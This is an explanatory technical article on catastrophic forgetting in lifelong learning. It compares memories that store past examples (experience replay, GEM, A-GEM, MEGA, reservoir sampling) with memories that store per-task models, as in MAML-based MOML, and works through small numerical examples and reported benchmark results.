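# Storing examples or storing models: two kinds of memory for learning many tasks, and what each does about catastrophic forgetting

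## Learning tasks in sequence, and what a memory can hold

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, is the area of machine learning concerned with training one system on a sequence of tasks while preserving its ability to do the earlier ones. A task here means a learning problem with its own data distribution, such as telling apart ten particular classes of image. People are fairly good at keeping old skills as they learn new ones. A pianist who takes up the violin, for example, can still play the piano. But an artificial neural network often does much worse on old tasks after training on a new one, and researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

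A common remedy for catastrophic forgetting is to give the system a memory. In most lifelong learning, this memory holds training examples from past tasks, but in some algorithms from the neighbouring field of meta-learning, it holds a set of model parameters for each task and no examples.

In 1986 Hinton and colleagues supposed that learning a new task would disturb older ones little, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on the older tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned, according to the history in van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi's *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). When new data come in, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, which is expensive.

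### Why a second task damages the first

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the loss fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

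A model with only two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Its output for the input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is the squared error. Task A has a single example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Task B also has one, the input (1, 0) with target 0. Both weights start at zero. On task A the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until they reach (1, 1), where the loss is zero. Training then continues on task B alone. The loss is now w₁², so gradient descent lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now solves task B, but its output for task A's input has fallen from 2 to 1.

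Training on task B damages task A because both tasks use w₁, and task B's loss has no term that rises when task A gets worse. The model has enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (0, 2) solve them exactly, and gradient descent on the sum of the two losses would find those weights. Full-sized networks behave the same way. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which forgets under sequential training can learn both tasks when their examples alternate. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) also attributes forgetting to the old task's absence from the objective during training on the new one.

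Permuted MNIST illustrates the size of catastrophic forgetting. It is a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits in which each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels. In *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on 17 such tasks in a row with no protection against it. The network's final accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was 47.6%.

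Large language models forget too. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the loss, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, to the output embeddings (the vectors with which a model scores each possible next piece of text) of tokens that seldom occur in the new data. This fits the two-weight picture rather well, since text without those tokens provides almost no evidence about when the model should produce them. Changing one optimizer setting for the output layer removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven configurations where training was stable. Repairing the same vectors after training recovered less than 5%. The training method also matters. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model learned scientific question answering faster through supervised fine-tuning than through reinforcement learning, but lost more of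 its earlier abilities.

### Measuring what a network has lost

The two usual measures come from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on task j's test data after the network has trained on tasks 1 to k in order. Average accuracy is the plain mean over all tasks so far:

A_k = (1/k) Σ_j a(k, j), with j running from 1 to k.

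This number hides a good deal. A network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and never learned the new one. Hence the forgetting measure, which looks only at old tasks. For each of them it takes the best accuracy the network reached at any earlier stage and subtracts the present accuracy, and then it averages the differences:

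F_k = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_j [ max over l < k of a(l, j) − a(k, j) ], with j running from 1 to k − 1.

Suppose a network trains on three tasks in sequence. By the end, its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60% on task 1 and from 80% to 75% on task 2. The drops are 30 and 5 points, so average forgetting is 17.5 points. If the network gets 85% on task 3, its average accuracy is 73.3%. A reader cannot tell from that average that accuracy fell six times as much on task 1 as on task 2.

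Forgetting is measured from a task's best earlier score, rather than its score just after the task was new, so that it includes any temporary gain the network later lost. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as later tasks are learned. Forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the peak, but would be only 0.2 if measured from the starting value, because that would leave out the gain from 0.7 to 0.8.

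A network can show low forgetting because it learned little in the first place. On Split AWA, a benchmark of animal photographs with five classes per task, Guo and colleagues measured forgetting of only 0.04 for plain sequential training, and no method in their comparison did better. But plain sequential training had an average accuracy of about 30%, where guessing would give roughly 20%, and their best method reached 55%. Forgetting and average accuracy should therefore be reported together. Chaudhry and colleagues add a third measure, intransigence, for the failure to learn new tasks. It is the gap between the accuracy of a reference model with access to all the data and the sequentially trained network's accuracy on its newest task.

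*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that the forgetting measure can count ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. A more serious concern is that accuracy can drop without the knowledge being lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier findings that a different prompt can bring back a language model's lost abilities, and that brief training on a few old examples can undo some forgetting. Accuracy measured at a single moment cannot distinguish knowledge that has been erased from knowledge the network still holds but fails to use. The difference may not matter much to someone who has to use the system at that moment, but it matters a lot for how large a memory has to be, because a few examples might be enough to recover what the network still holds.

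### Three conditions that change the problem

Whether a given memory helps depends heavily on the setting, and three features of the setting will come up throughout.

In the standard benchmarks, old tasks do not return. The network trains on each task once and then loses access to its data, except for whatever a memory has kept. Outside the benchmarks, data from an old task may well turn up again, giving the system a chance to relearn the task or refresh what it stored about it. A method that works when tasks repeat may do nothing for a task that never returns.

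Settings also differ in whether the system receives a task label at test time, which tells it which task an input belongs to. With a label, forgetting is easy to avoid by training a separate network for each task, keeping them all, and using the label to choose one. The difficulty is then to do better than this with fewer resources, by letting tasks share what they have in common.

The last question is whether new classes join one common classifier, which researchers call class-incremental learning. Suppose a network first learns pianos and guitars, then saxophones and violins. If it is given a task label, it only has to choose within a pair. In the class-incremental case, it must choose among all four instruments. Remembering each pair perfectly would not be enough to tell a guitar from a violin, because no training step showed the network the two together.

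In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) measured how much the last two conditions matter. They split the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained the same basic network under three sets of rules. Two were the cases just described. The third was an intermediate case, domain-incremental learning, in which there is no task label but every task has the same possible answers (here, even or odd).

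| What the network must do at test time | Trained in sequence, no protection | Trained on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two digits, task label given | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Choose between two shared answers, no label | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Choose among all ten digits, no label | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Guessing would score 50% under the first two sets of rules, so 60.1% is close to total loss. A network would score almost exactly 19.9% if it got the last pair of digits right and every other digit wrong. Separate networks, which need the label, reached 99.6% in the top row. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting" therefore means little unless we know which row it refers to.

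### Meta-learning and MAML

Meta-learning also uses many tasks, but to learn a starting point, or a procedure, that makes it possible to learn a new task from little data. Its best-known algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML trains one set of shared parameters w, the meta-model. The meta-model may do poorly on every task as it stands, as long as it does well on each after a small correction with that task's data.

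With n tasks, and L_i(w) for the expected loss of parameters w on task i, the objective to minimise is

F(w) = (1/n) Σ L_i(w − α∇L_i(w)).

The expression inside the outer brackets is the inner step. It starts from w, takes one gradient step of size α on task i, and arrives at the personalized model for that task. L_i then scores the personalized model, in practice on fresh samples from the same task. The outer step changes the meta-model so as to lower the average of these scores:

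w ← w − η∇F(w),

where η is another step size. Since the personalized model depends on w partly through a gradient, ∇F involves second derivatives. Task i contributes (I − α∇²L_i(w)) ∇L_i(w − α∇L_i(w)), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L_i the matrix of second derivatives. Training repeats the cycle: draw a batch of tasks, take the inner step for each, then take one outer step.

An example with one parameter shows which meta-model this objective favors. Let task 1 have loss ½(w + 1)² and task 2 have loss ½(w − 1)², with α = 0.5. By symmetry, the best meta-model is w = 0, which solves neither task and has a loss of 0.5 on both. One inner step on task 1 moves w to −0.5 and reduces the loss on that task to 0.125. One inner step on task 2 moves w from 0 to +0.5 and reduces the loss on that task to 0.125 as well. The meta-model lies midway between the two solutions and can improve quickly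 on either task, but only with data from that task.

Retention is a different aim, measured by accuracy on past tasks. A lifelong learner has to perform an old task when asked, usually without retraining on it. Finn and colleagues instead tested MAML on tasks held out of training, after adapting it to a few examples of each. Sodhani and colleagues observe that meta-learning research generally leaves catastrophic forgetting aside. The usual training procedure gives forgetting little chance to occur, because it repeatedly draws tasks from the same pool and old tasks keep returning.

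### Two memories under one name

Wang, Yuan and colleagues' *Memory-Based Optimization Methods for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning and Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) combines the two fields by adding a memory to MAML. In practice, MAML's inner step relies on a small sample of a task's data. Unless the samples are very large, noise in the resulting estimate can keep training from converging to a point where the gradient of F is zero. The paper's algorithm, MOML, therefore keeps a running estimate u_i of the personalized model for each task i.

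Wang and colleagues recommend their algorithms for continual learning because the algorithms need only a few tasks at each iteration, and only a few may be available in that setting. They do not base this recommendation on any protection against forgetting. In their related-work section, they distinguish their memory, which tracks the individual models of different tasks, from the memory in lifelong learning, which stores some of the training data.

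One of the works they cite for lifelong learning, by Guo and colleagues, fits the description. The two papers share an author, Tianbao Yang. Its episodic memory for Permuted MNIST holds 250 examples per task, and training uses them to adjust updates that would harm old tasks. Another work they cite, on elastic weight consolidation by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, fits badly. This method keeps the network's parameters from the end of each earlier task and a number for how important each parameter was. It stores no examples, yet its purpose is to prevent forgetting. The distinction between storing examples and storing parameters is therefore real, but it is not the same as the distinction between memories that protect old tasks and memories that do not.

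We can compare such memories by what they store and how the stored material could protect an old task. Stored examples can put back into training the term for task A that was missing when the two-weight model trained on task B. Stored parameters could hold the current weights near their old values, or the system could run the stored parameters when the old task comes up, provided that something identifies the task. MOML uses the stored u_i to calculate the next update to w, and it is far from obvious that this does anything to protect a task that never returns.

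## Stored examples: how a replay buffer acts on training

A single stored example from task A restores the loss term that the two-weight model lacked while it trained on task B. The system runs the old input through the current model, computes the loss and its gradient, and uses that gradient in the next update. Methods differ in how they use the old gradient, and the simplest has worked better than the inventors of the more elaborate ones expected.

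### What the buffer contains

An episodic memory, or replay buffer, holds a small subset M_i of the training examples from each past task i. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) formally defines M_i as m examples drawn uniformly at random, without replacement, from the task's n examples, where m is much smaller than n.

A stored example includes at least an input x and its correct output y. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) also stored a task label t, making each entry a triplet (x, t, y). Their network for photographs had a separate output layer for each task and used t to select the layer for a stored image. A network with one shared output layer does not need t for this purpose.

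For a language model, a buffer entry may be a chunk of raw text, as in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026). The text needs no separate labels because the model is trained to predict each next token. DER, an earlier method described in *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026), stores the model's logits (its raw scores for each class) with each example and trains the current model to reproduce them. The logits record how an old model behaved on a few inputs but include none of its parameters.

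### Filling a buffer of fixed size

If the system knows where one task ends and the next begins, filling the buffer is easy. If the buffer holds M examples and there are T tasks, each task gets M/T places. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato kept the last examples of each task, while later work mostly picks examples from each task at random.

Often the system knows neither the task boundaries nor how much data will come. The usual solution is reservoir sampling, which Vitter published in 1985. The buffer has M places, numbered from 0 to M − 1, and the first M examples fill them. For each later example, the system draws a whole number r uniformly from 0 to n, where n is the number of examples that came before it. If r is less than M, the new example replaces the one in place r. Otherwise the system discards the new example.

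This rule gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. The newest example enters with probability M/(n + 1). Suppose each older example was in the buffer with probability M/n before the draw. Only one of the n + 1 possible draws would evict a given stored example, so it stays with probability n/(n + 1). Each older example is therefore in the buffer after the draw with probability (M/n) × n/(n + 1) = M/(n + 1). With 100 places and 10,000 examples, each example has a 1% chance of being in the buffer.

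*Beyond Class Marginals* still calls reservoir sampling standard in online continual learning. The method's weakness is that the buffer copies the proportions of the stream, so a task with ten times as much data gets about ten times as many places, and a very small buffer can lose a class by chance. A ring buffer avoids this by reserving a fixed number of places for each class and keeping the latest examples in them.

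Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, compared ring buffers with reservoir sampling on Split CIFAR, a benchmark of small photographs with five new classes per task. The ring buffer was more accurate (56.2% to 53.1%) when there was room for one example per class on average, but reservoir sampling was more accurate (68.5% to 64.3%) when there was room for thirteen. In language models, *SuRe* (2025) found that a reservoir did worse than a buffer with equal numbers of random examples from each dataset, probably because of imbalance between classes.

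### Experience replay

The most direct use of the buffer is to train on it. At each step, experience replay takes a batch of new examples and a random batch of the same size from the buffer, stacks them, and makes one gradient update on the combined loss. The update uses the average of g, the gradient on the new batch, and g_ref, the reference gradient, which is computed on the stored batch.

In the two-weight model, this turns training on task B into gradient descent on the sum of both losses, scaled by one half, which only changes the step size. Training therefore leads to the weights (0, 2).

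With more old tasks, the mix of examples in the stacked batch matters. In *Learning to Continually Learn Rapidly from Few and Noisy Data*, Kuo, Harandi and colleagues (2021) wrote the replay update as a sum over tasks, with each task's gradient weighted in proportion to its number of examples in the batch. If the batch has ten new examples and two from each of five old tasks, the new task gets half the weight and each old task gets a tenth.

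Their own experiments show how this can go wrong. On ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, they added ten stored images from each old task to every batch of ten new ones. Replay retained the first task about as well as GEM, a rival method described below (80.6% against 80.7%), but its average accuracy was much lower (69.4% against 79.4%). Kuo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the old tasks. A simpler explanation seems at least as likely. By the tenth task, 90 of the 100 images in a batch were old, so the new task had only a tenth of the weight. Their remedy, learning a separate step size for every parameter and every task, raised the average to 82.2%.

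Most implementations fix the share of old data instead. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) did so in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its method, CLEAR, used half new and half stored experience, needed no task labels, and penalized the system when its behavior on stored experience drifted from what it had been. The system trained on three simulated environments in rotation, and its score in each was the average reward over all of training. In the environment with keys and doors, separate training scored 19.9, sequential training without replay 10.9, and CLEAR 18.1. Training on stored experience alone scored only 13.4, because a new task makes up a small part of a full buffer and the system learns it slowly.

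Relearning could explain part of the result, because training rotated through the environments and the system returned to each one. But Rolnick and colleagues also saw little or no drop in performance when training switched to another environment, so relearning cannot explain all of it.

The same method now works at a much larger scale. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of up to six billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. The buffer was stored on disk with no size limit, so the scarce resource was computing time. Filling a quarter of each batch with old text was a better use of that time than making the model bigger, but filling half of each batch was not.

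### GEM: the buffer as a constraint

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected plain replay because, they wrote, minimizing the loss on the stored examples together with the new loss "results in overfitting to the examples stored". Their method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), instead uses the buffer to check each update. While the model learns task t, its loss on the stored examples of each earlier task must not rise above its level when task t began. The loss may fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on earlier ones.

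Checking that condition literally would mean keeping the old model, or at least its losses. GEM replaces it with a condition on each single step. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss on task k's stored examples, and let g̃ be the direction the update will use. A step of size η changes the parameters by −ηg̃, and to first order it changes task k's loss by

−η ⟨g̃, g_k⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The old loss does not rise as long as the dot product is zero or positive, or in other words as long as the two directions are at most 90 degrees apart. If the new gradient g meets this condition for every old task, GEM uses g as it is. If not, it looks for the nearest direction that does:

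minimize ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every k < t.

This is a quadratic program, which means a quadratic objective with linear constraints. Its unknown is a vector as long as the list of network parameters, and one of the networks had 1,109,240 of them. But the solution always has the form

g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k, with every v_k ≥ 0,

so it is enough to find one number per old task. GEM finds them by solving the dual problem, an equivalent program in the v_k alone, which had at most 19 unknowns in these experiments. A task whose constraint is satisfied with room to spare gets v_k = 0.

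On 20 tasks of handwritten digits, with a different rotation angle for each task, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86%. The same network reached 53% without protection against forgetting, and 83% when it saw all the data shuffled together. With GEM, final accuracy on the earlier tasks was on average about five points higher than just after the network learned them.

GEM's guarantee holds for the stored examples, and for the rest of an old task only so far as those examples are representative. It is also only a first-order guarantee, so a step of finite length can still increase the loss on the stored examples. GEM is also slow, because every update needs a gradient for every old task, computed over all of that task's stored examples.

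### A-GEM: one constraint for all old tasks

To reduce the cost, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with one. A-GEM (Averaged GEM) draws a random batch from the whole buffer, computes a single reference gradient g_ref, and requires only ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0. If g already satisfies this, A-GEM uses g. Otherwise the nearest permitted direction has a closed form:

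g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩) g_ref.

The formula removes from g exactly the part that points against g_ref.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a new gradient g = (2, 1) and a reference gradient g_ref = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so an uncorrected step of size η would raise the old loss by η. Since ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩ = 2, A-GEM adds half of g_ref to g and gets (1.5, 1.5). This new gradient has a dot product of zero with g_ref, so the corrected step leaves the old loss unchanged to first order.

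A-GEM can raise the loss on an individual old task, however, because it constrains only the average loss over old tasks. Suppose that g_ref is the average over two old tasks with gradients (−3, 1) and (1, 1). A-GEM's step along (1.5, 1.5) raises the first task's loss by 3η and lowers the second's by 3η. GEM constrains each task's loss separately, so its step is along (0.5, 1.5), which leaves the first task's loss unchanged and lowers the second's by 2η. GEM therefore protects better against the worst case, but in this example it learns the new task more slowly, lowering that task's loss by 2.5η, compared with 4.5η for A-GEM.

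In practice the two methods had similar accuracy, but A-GEM was about 100 times faster, partly because it had fewer corrections to make. Chaudhry and colleagues found that as tasks accumulated, nearly every GEM update broke at least one constraint, while the violation rate for A-GEM levelled off much lower.

Researchers still use both methods. In *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA*, Tekmen, Yin and Tong (2026) applied them to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, training only small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. On three news-classification tasks, GEM reached 77.5% accuracy and A-GEM 76.0%. A faster approximation of GEM reached 77.4% and cut the time per correction from about two seconds to two thousandths of a second. Their claim that the approximation is "decisively more accurate" than A-GEM is hard to accept, because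 results varied by two to three points between runs and average forgetting was 10 to 11 points for all three methods. They did not compare any of the methods with plain replay, which would have been the most useful comparison.

### One formula for all of them

Guo and colleagues noticed that these methods all take a step along a mixture of two gradients:

α₁ g + α₂ g_ref.

For plain replay, both weights are constant and equal. For A-GEM, α₁ is always 1, and α₂ is zero unless the gradients conflict. If they do, α₂ is just large enough to cancel the conflict. GEM has the same form, but with a separate reference gradient and weight for each old task.

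Their complaint about GEM and A-GEM was that α₁ never changes. The new task gets the same emphasis whether the model is still bad at it or has already mastered it. So they proposed two schemes, under the name MEGA, that set the weights from the current losses. Write ℓ for the loss on the new batch and ℓ_ref for the loss on the stored batch. MEGA-I uses

α₁ = 1 and α₂ = ℓ_ref / ℓ if ℓ is above a small threshold,

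α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 otherwise.

The old tasks get more weight in the update when the model is doing badly on them. Once the model has nearly learned the new batch, the old tasks get all the weight.

MEGA-II rotates g without changing its length. It picks the direction that maximizes ℓ times the cosine of the angle to g, plus ℓ_ref times the cosine of the angle to g_ref. The update is g if the old loss ℓ_ref is zero, and it points along g_ref if the new loss ℓ is zero.

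The table applies each rule to the earlier gradients, with a new loss of 0.5 and an old loss of 1. The changes in loss are first-order estimates for a step of size η.

| Rule | α₁ | α₂ | Direction used | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | +η | −5η |
| A-GEM | 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | −4.5η |
| Plain sum (replay) | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | −η | −4η |
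| MEGA-I | 1 | 2 | (0, 3) | −3η | −3η |
| MEGA-II | 0.52 | 1.64 | (−0.60, 2.15) | −2.76η | −0.95η |

The other three rules keep training the model on old tasks, but A-GEM's correction does nothing to reduce the loss on them. It stops that loss from rising when the old and new gradients conflict, and when they agree, the buffer has no effect on the update.

### How much the clever weighting adds

Guo and colleagues tested the schemes in 2019 on four image benchmarks, using the A-GEM paper's protocol. Each benchmark had 20 tasks, three for choosing settings and 17 for the run itself. The network saw each training example once, except for those in the buffer. The buffer held 250 examples per task for Permuted MNIST, 65 for Split CIFAR, 50 for Split CUB (bird species, ten per task) and 100 for Split AWA. They also ran MEGA-I with both weights fixed at 1, which amounts to plain replay.

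| Average accuracy after 17 tasks | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR | Split CUB | Split AWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 89.3% | 61.3% | 61.8% | 45.0% |
| Plain sum | 90.7% | 64.7% | 79.4% | 53.6% |
| MEGA-I | 91.1% | 66.1% | 79.7% | 54.8% |
| MEGA-II | 91.2% | 66.1% | 80.6% | 54.3% |

Most of the gain over A-GEM appears without adaptive weights, though the paper presents the results as a success for them. The plain sum accounts for 17.6 of MEGA-I's 17.9 extra points on Split CUB and 3.4 of 4.8 on Split CIFAR. The adaptive weights add less than the variation between runs on every benchmark except Permuted MNIST, where they still add less than half a point.

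Adaptive weighting may matter more when data are scarce. With only 200 to 600 examples per task, MEGA-II did better than MEGA-I. Guo and colleagues explain that the new gradient is then much longer than the reference gradient and dominates MEGA-I's mixture, whereas MEGA-II uses only the gradients' directions.

Reduced forgetting also accounts for less than half of the 18-point gain on Split CUB. The forgetting measure fell by seven points, from 0.08 with A-GEM to 0.01 with MEGA-I, so the rest must come from higher peak accuracy on the tasks. The single-pass protocol is probably a large part of the reason. A bird task has 300 training images, which in batches of ten gives 30 updates, and each update can draw 128 images from the buffer. Late in the run, the network therefore goes through almost 4,000 stored images for every 300 new ones. A-GEM computes gradients on just as many stored images,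 but uses those gradients only when they conflict with the new task's gradient. The repeated use of stored images would also explain how MEGA could beat a network trained on all the tasks together, which had been regarded as the upper limit but saw each image only once.

Other comparisons from the same year had similar results. In their study of tiny memories, Chaudhry and colleagues found that plain replay outperformed A-GEM on all four of their benchmarks. With ten stored examples per class on Split CUB, replay with reservoir sampling scored 76.5% and A-GEM scored 62.5%. Replay also trained faster than A-GEM. Training on Split CIFAR took 116 seconds with replay, 230 with A-GEM, and 87 with no protection against forgetting.

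*Sentence Embedding Alignment for Lifelong Relation Extraction* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019; not the group behind MOML) compared replay with the original GEM. Replay was slightly better on two text benchmarks (62.0% against 59.8%, and 80.8% against 79.6%) and equal or nearly equal on two image benchmarks. GEM was clearly better only on rotated digits (86.0% against 82.8%).

These results are old and come from small networks, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems. But given these results, we still need to answer Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's objection by explaining why training repeatedly on the same few examples doesn't ruin the old task.

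Chaudhry and colleagues examined this with two tasks of rotated digits and a buffer of ten images, one per digit. The network had 85% accuracy on the first task after learning it, but further training on the ten images alone reduced this to 40%, the overfitting that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had predicted. When the network trained on the ten images together with the second task's data, it still memorized the images, but it did better on the first task than a network trained only on the second task's data. The new data seem to act as a regularizer, keeping the network from fitting the ten images in a way that doesn't generalize. This depends on the tasks having something in common. When the rotation made them nearly contradictory (an upside-down 2 can look like a 5), mixed training left accuracy on the first task at only 30%, lower than training on the ten images alone.

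A-GEM had the opposite problem. It did not even reach full accuracy on the examples in its own buffer.

### Making the gradients agree

All the rules so far take the two gradients as given and decide how to combine them. It is also possible to train the model so that they conflict less often. Meta-experience replay, which Riemer and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with a meta-learning algorithm called Reptile. Training runs as usual on batches of new and stored examples, but every k steps the parameters move most of the way back to where they were k steps earlier:

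θ ← θ_old + ε(θ − θ_old).

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* set k to 500 and ε to 0.1, so the model kept a tenth of the change in its parameters over each 500 steps. For small learning rates, this procedure approximately minimizes the sum of the batch losses minus a multiple of the dot products between the batches' gradients. It therefore favors parameters at which a step that helps one batch also helps the others. Replay made training more stable both with and without this procedure, which added almost no overhead.

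One meta-learning algorithm keeps a copy of the model's parameters and helps reduce forgetting, but the copy is only 500 steps old and belongs to no particular task. The old tasks enter the calculation through the old text in the batches.

### A gradient that keeps up with the model

The two-weight model shows why the buffer has to hold the examples themselves. At the end of task A, with weights (1, 1), the loss on task A's example is zero, and so is its gradient. A-GEM therefore finds no conflict at the first update on task B. With a step size of 0.1, that update lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.8, which changes the output for task A's input from 2 to 1.8.

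At the new weights, the stored example again has a nonzero gradient, (−0.4, −0.4). This conflicts with task B's gradient of (1.6, 0), so A-GEM starts to correct the updates. From here on, each update lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount, and training ends at (0, 1.8). The output for task A stays at 1.8, whereas training without a memory would have lowered it to 1. A-GEM prevents any further drop but never reverses the first drop of 0.2, because its constraint only keeps the stored example's loss from rising from one step to the next. Plain replay ends at (0, 2), because the stored example keeps contributing a gradient until its loss is back to zero.

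Suppose the buffer had stored task A's gradient from the end of training instead of the example. That gradient was zero, so it would not have constrained any later update, and the model would have forgotten task A as if it had no memory. The reference gradient is useful only because the system can recompute it at the model's current parameters, which requires the input, the correct output and the loss function.

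Replay works even if task A never comes back, and it does not need a copy of the old model. It needs a task label at test time only if the network has separate output layers. When all classes share one output layer, replay also gives the network a direct comparison between old and new classes that sequential training never provides, because a batch can contain both a stored guitar example and a new violin example.

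## How many stored examples are enough, and when replay fails

When a paper reports that 1% was enough, the figure may be the share of old examples kept in the buffer or the share of training spent replaying them. These are very different claims, because buffer size and replay frequency can be set independently.

In *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019) used a replay rate of 1%. They trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on five text-classification datasets in a row, with 575,000 examples in total and no signal of where one dataset ended. After every 10,000 new examples, the system made one update on 100 old ones. It made only about 57 replay updates in the whole run, but drew them from a store of every example seen so far. Their method, MbPA++, also used the store at test time. For each test input, it retrieved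 the 32 most similar stored examples, took 30 gradient steps on them, made its prediction and discarded the adapted weights.

Average accuracy was 18.4% with no memory, 57.8% with replay alone, 68.8% with test-time adaptation alone and 70.6% with both (MbPA++). Joint training on all the datasets reached 73.6%. The figure for replay alone probably understates how well replay prevents forgetting. It averages four dataset orders, and replay reached 65% to 67% in three of them but 44.6% in the fourth. In that order, accuracy was only 33.4% on the last dataset, which the model had no time to forget. BERT did just as badly on that dataset when it trained on nothing else, so this looks more like a failure to learn than forgetting. Keeping a random tenth of the examples lowered the accuracy of MbPA++ by only three points, to 67.6%.

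Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a little replay can be enough because learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it, so the old tasks need only small corrections.

### Keeping 1% or 2% of the data

Storing 1% of the examples can also be enough, at least on simple tasks. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, tested BERT and ALBERT, a variant that uses the same weights in every layer. Each input was a shuffled chain of short equations. Every equation defined a new variable by applying one operation to the previous variable in the chain, and the model had to find all the values. Each of the three tasks had two operations, leaving a triangle unchanged or reflecting it, and the axis of reflection differed between tasks.

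The models trained on each task for 100 passes through its data. Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell to nearly 0%. Redman and colleagues then kept 1% of the past training data and mixed it at random with the new data, using small versions of both models with six layers and one attention head per layer. This removed nearly all the forgetting and did not slow the learning of new tasks. However, the three tasks were a favorable case for replay because they have the same structure and differ only in which reflection they use, so a few examples may be enough to tell them apart.

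In a second set of tasks from the same study, replay helped but fell well short of training on the full range of chains. The test inputs combined operations from different tasks in one chain, and no stored input contained such a mixture. ALBERT scored about 35% without replay and nearly 60% with it, against 85% when it trained on the full range. BERT's results were similar. When Redman and colleagues added training chains that mixed old and new operations, ALBERT came close to the result of full training, but BERT did not, apparently because it had already learned a shortcut that does not generalize.

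On harder tasks, a larger store keeps helping. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3 language model with 600 million parameters on 15 text-generation tasks, with 1,000 training examples each. The average final score was 8.2 without protection against forgetting and 34.6 with ordinary mixed replay from a 2% buffer (20 examples per task). The paper's own method reached 42.5 with the same buffer, on one order of the tasks. It reached 43.5 with a 5% buffer, 43.9 with 10% and 46.4 with 50%, while joint training reached 48.2. Making the store 25 times larger therefore added about four points, half of what the method had gained over mixed replay with 20 examples per task.

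### Setting the share of replay from measured losses

A fixed share of replay spends the same effort on old text whether or not the model has forgotten it. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, instead let old and new text compete for places in each batch. Write ℓ(x; θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on a passage x. The current model has parameters θ_t and the original model θ₀. A third model, with parameters θ_A, has trained on the new domain alone until it stopped improving. The scores are

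new passage: ℓ(x; θ_t) − ℓ(x; θ_A)

old passage: ℓ(x; θ_t) − ℓ(x; θ₀).

A new passage's score estimates how much the model can still learn from it, and an old passage's score measures how much the model has forgotten. At each step, the system scores twice as many passages as fit in a batch, half of them old, ranks them all together, and trains on the top half.

Suppose a legal passage has a loss of 2.4 and the legal specialist reaches 2.0, so the passage scores 0.4. A general passage whose loss has risen from 1.8 to 1.9 scores 0.1, and another whose loss has risen from 2.5 to 3.1 scores 0.6. If the batch has room for two passages, it takes the legal passage and the second general one. Every old passage scores zero at the start of training, so nearly all the training is on new text at first, and replay increases as the model forgets.

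Replay on Demand measures the rise in the old loss directly, whereas GEM checks gradients as a substitute. The measurement takes little compute because the losses under θ₀ never change, so the system can compute them once and store them with the text.

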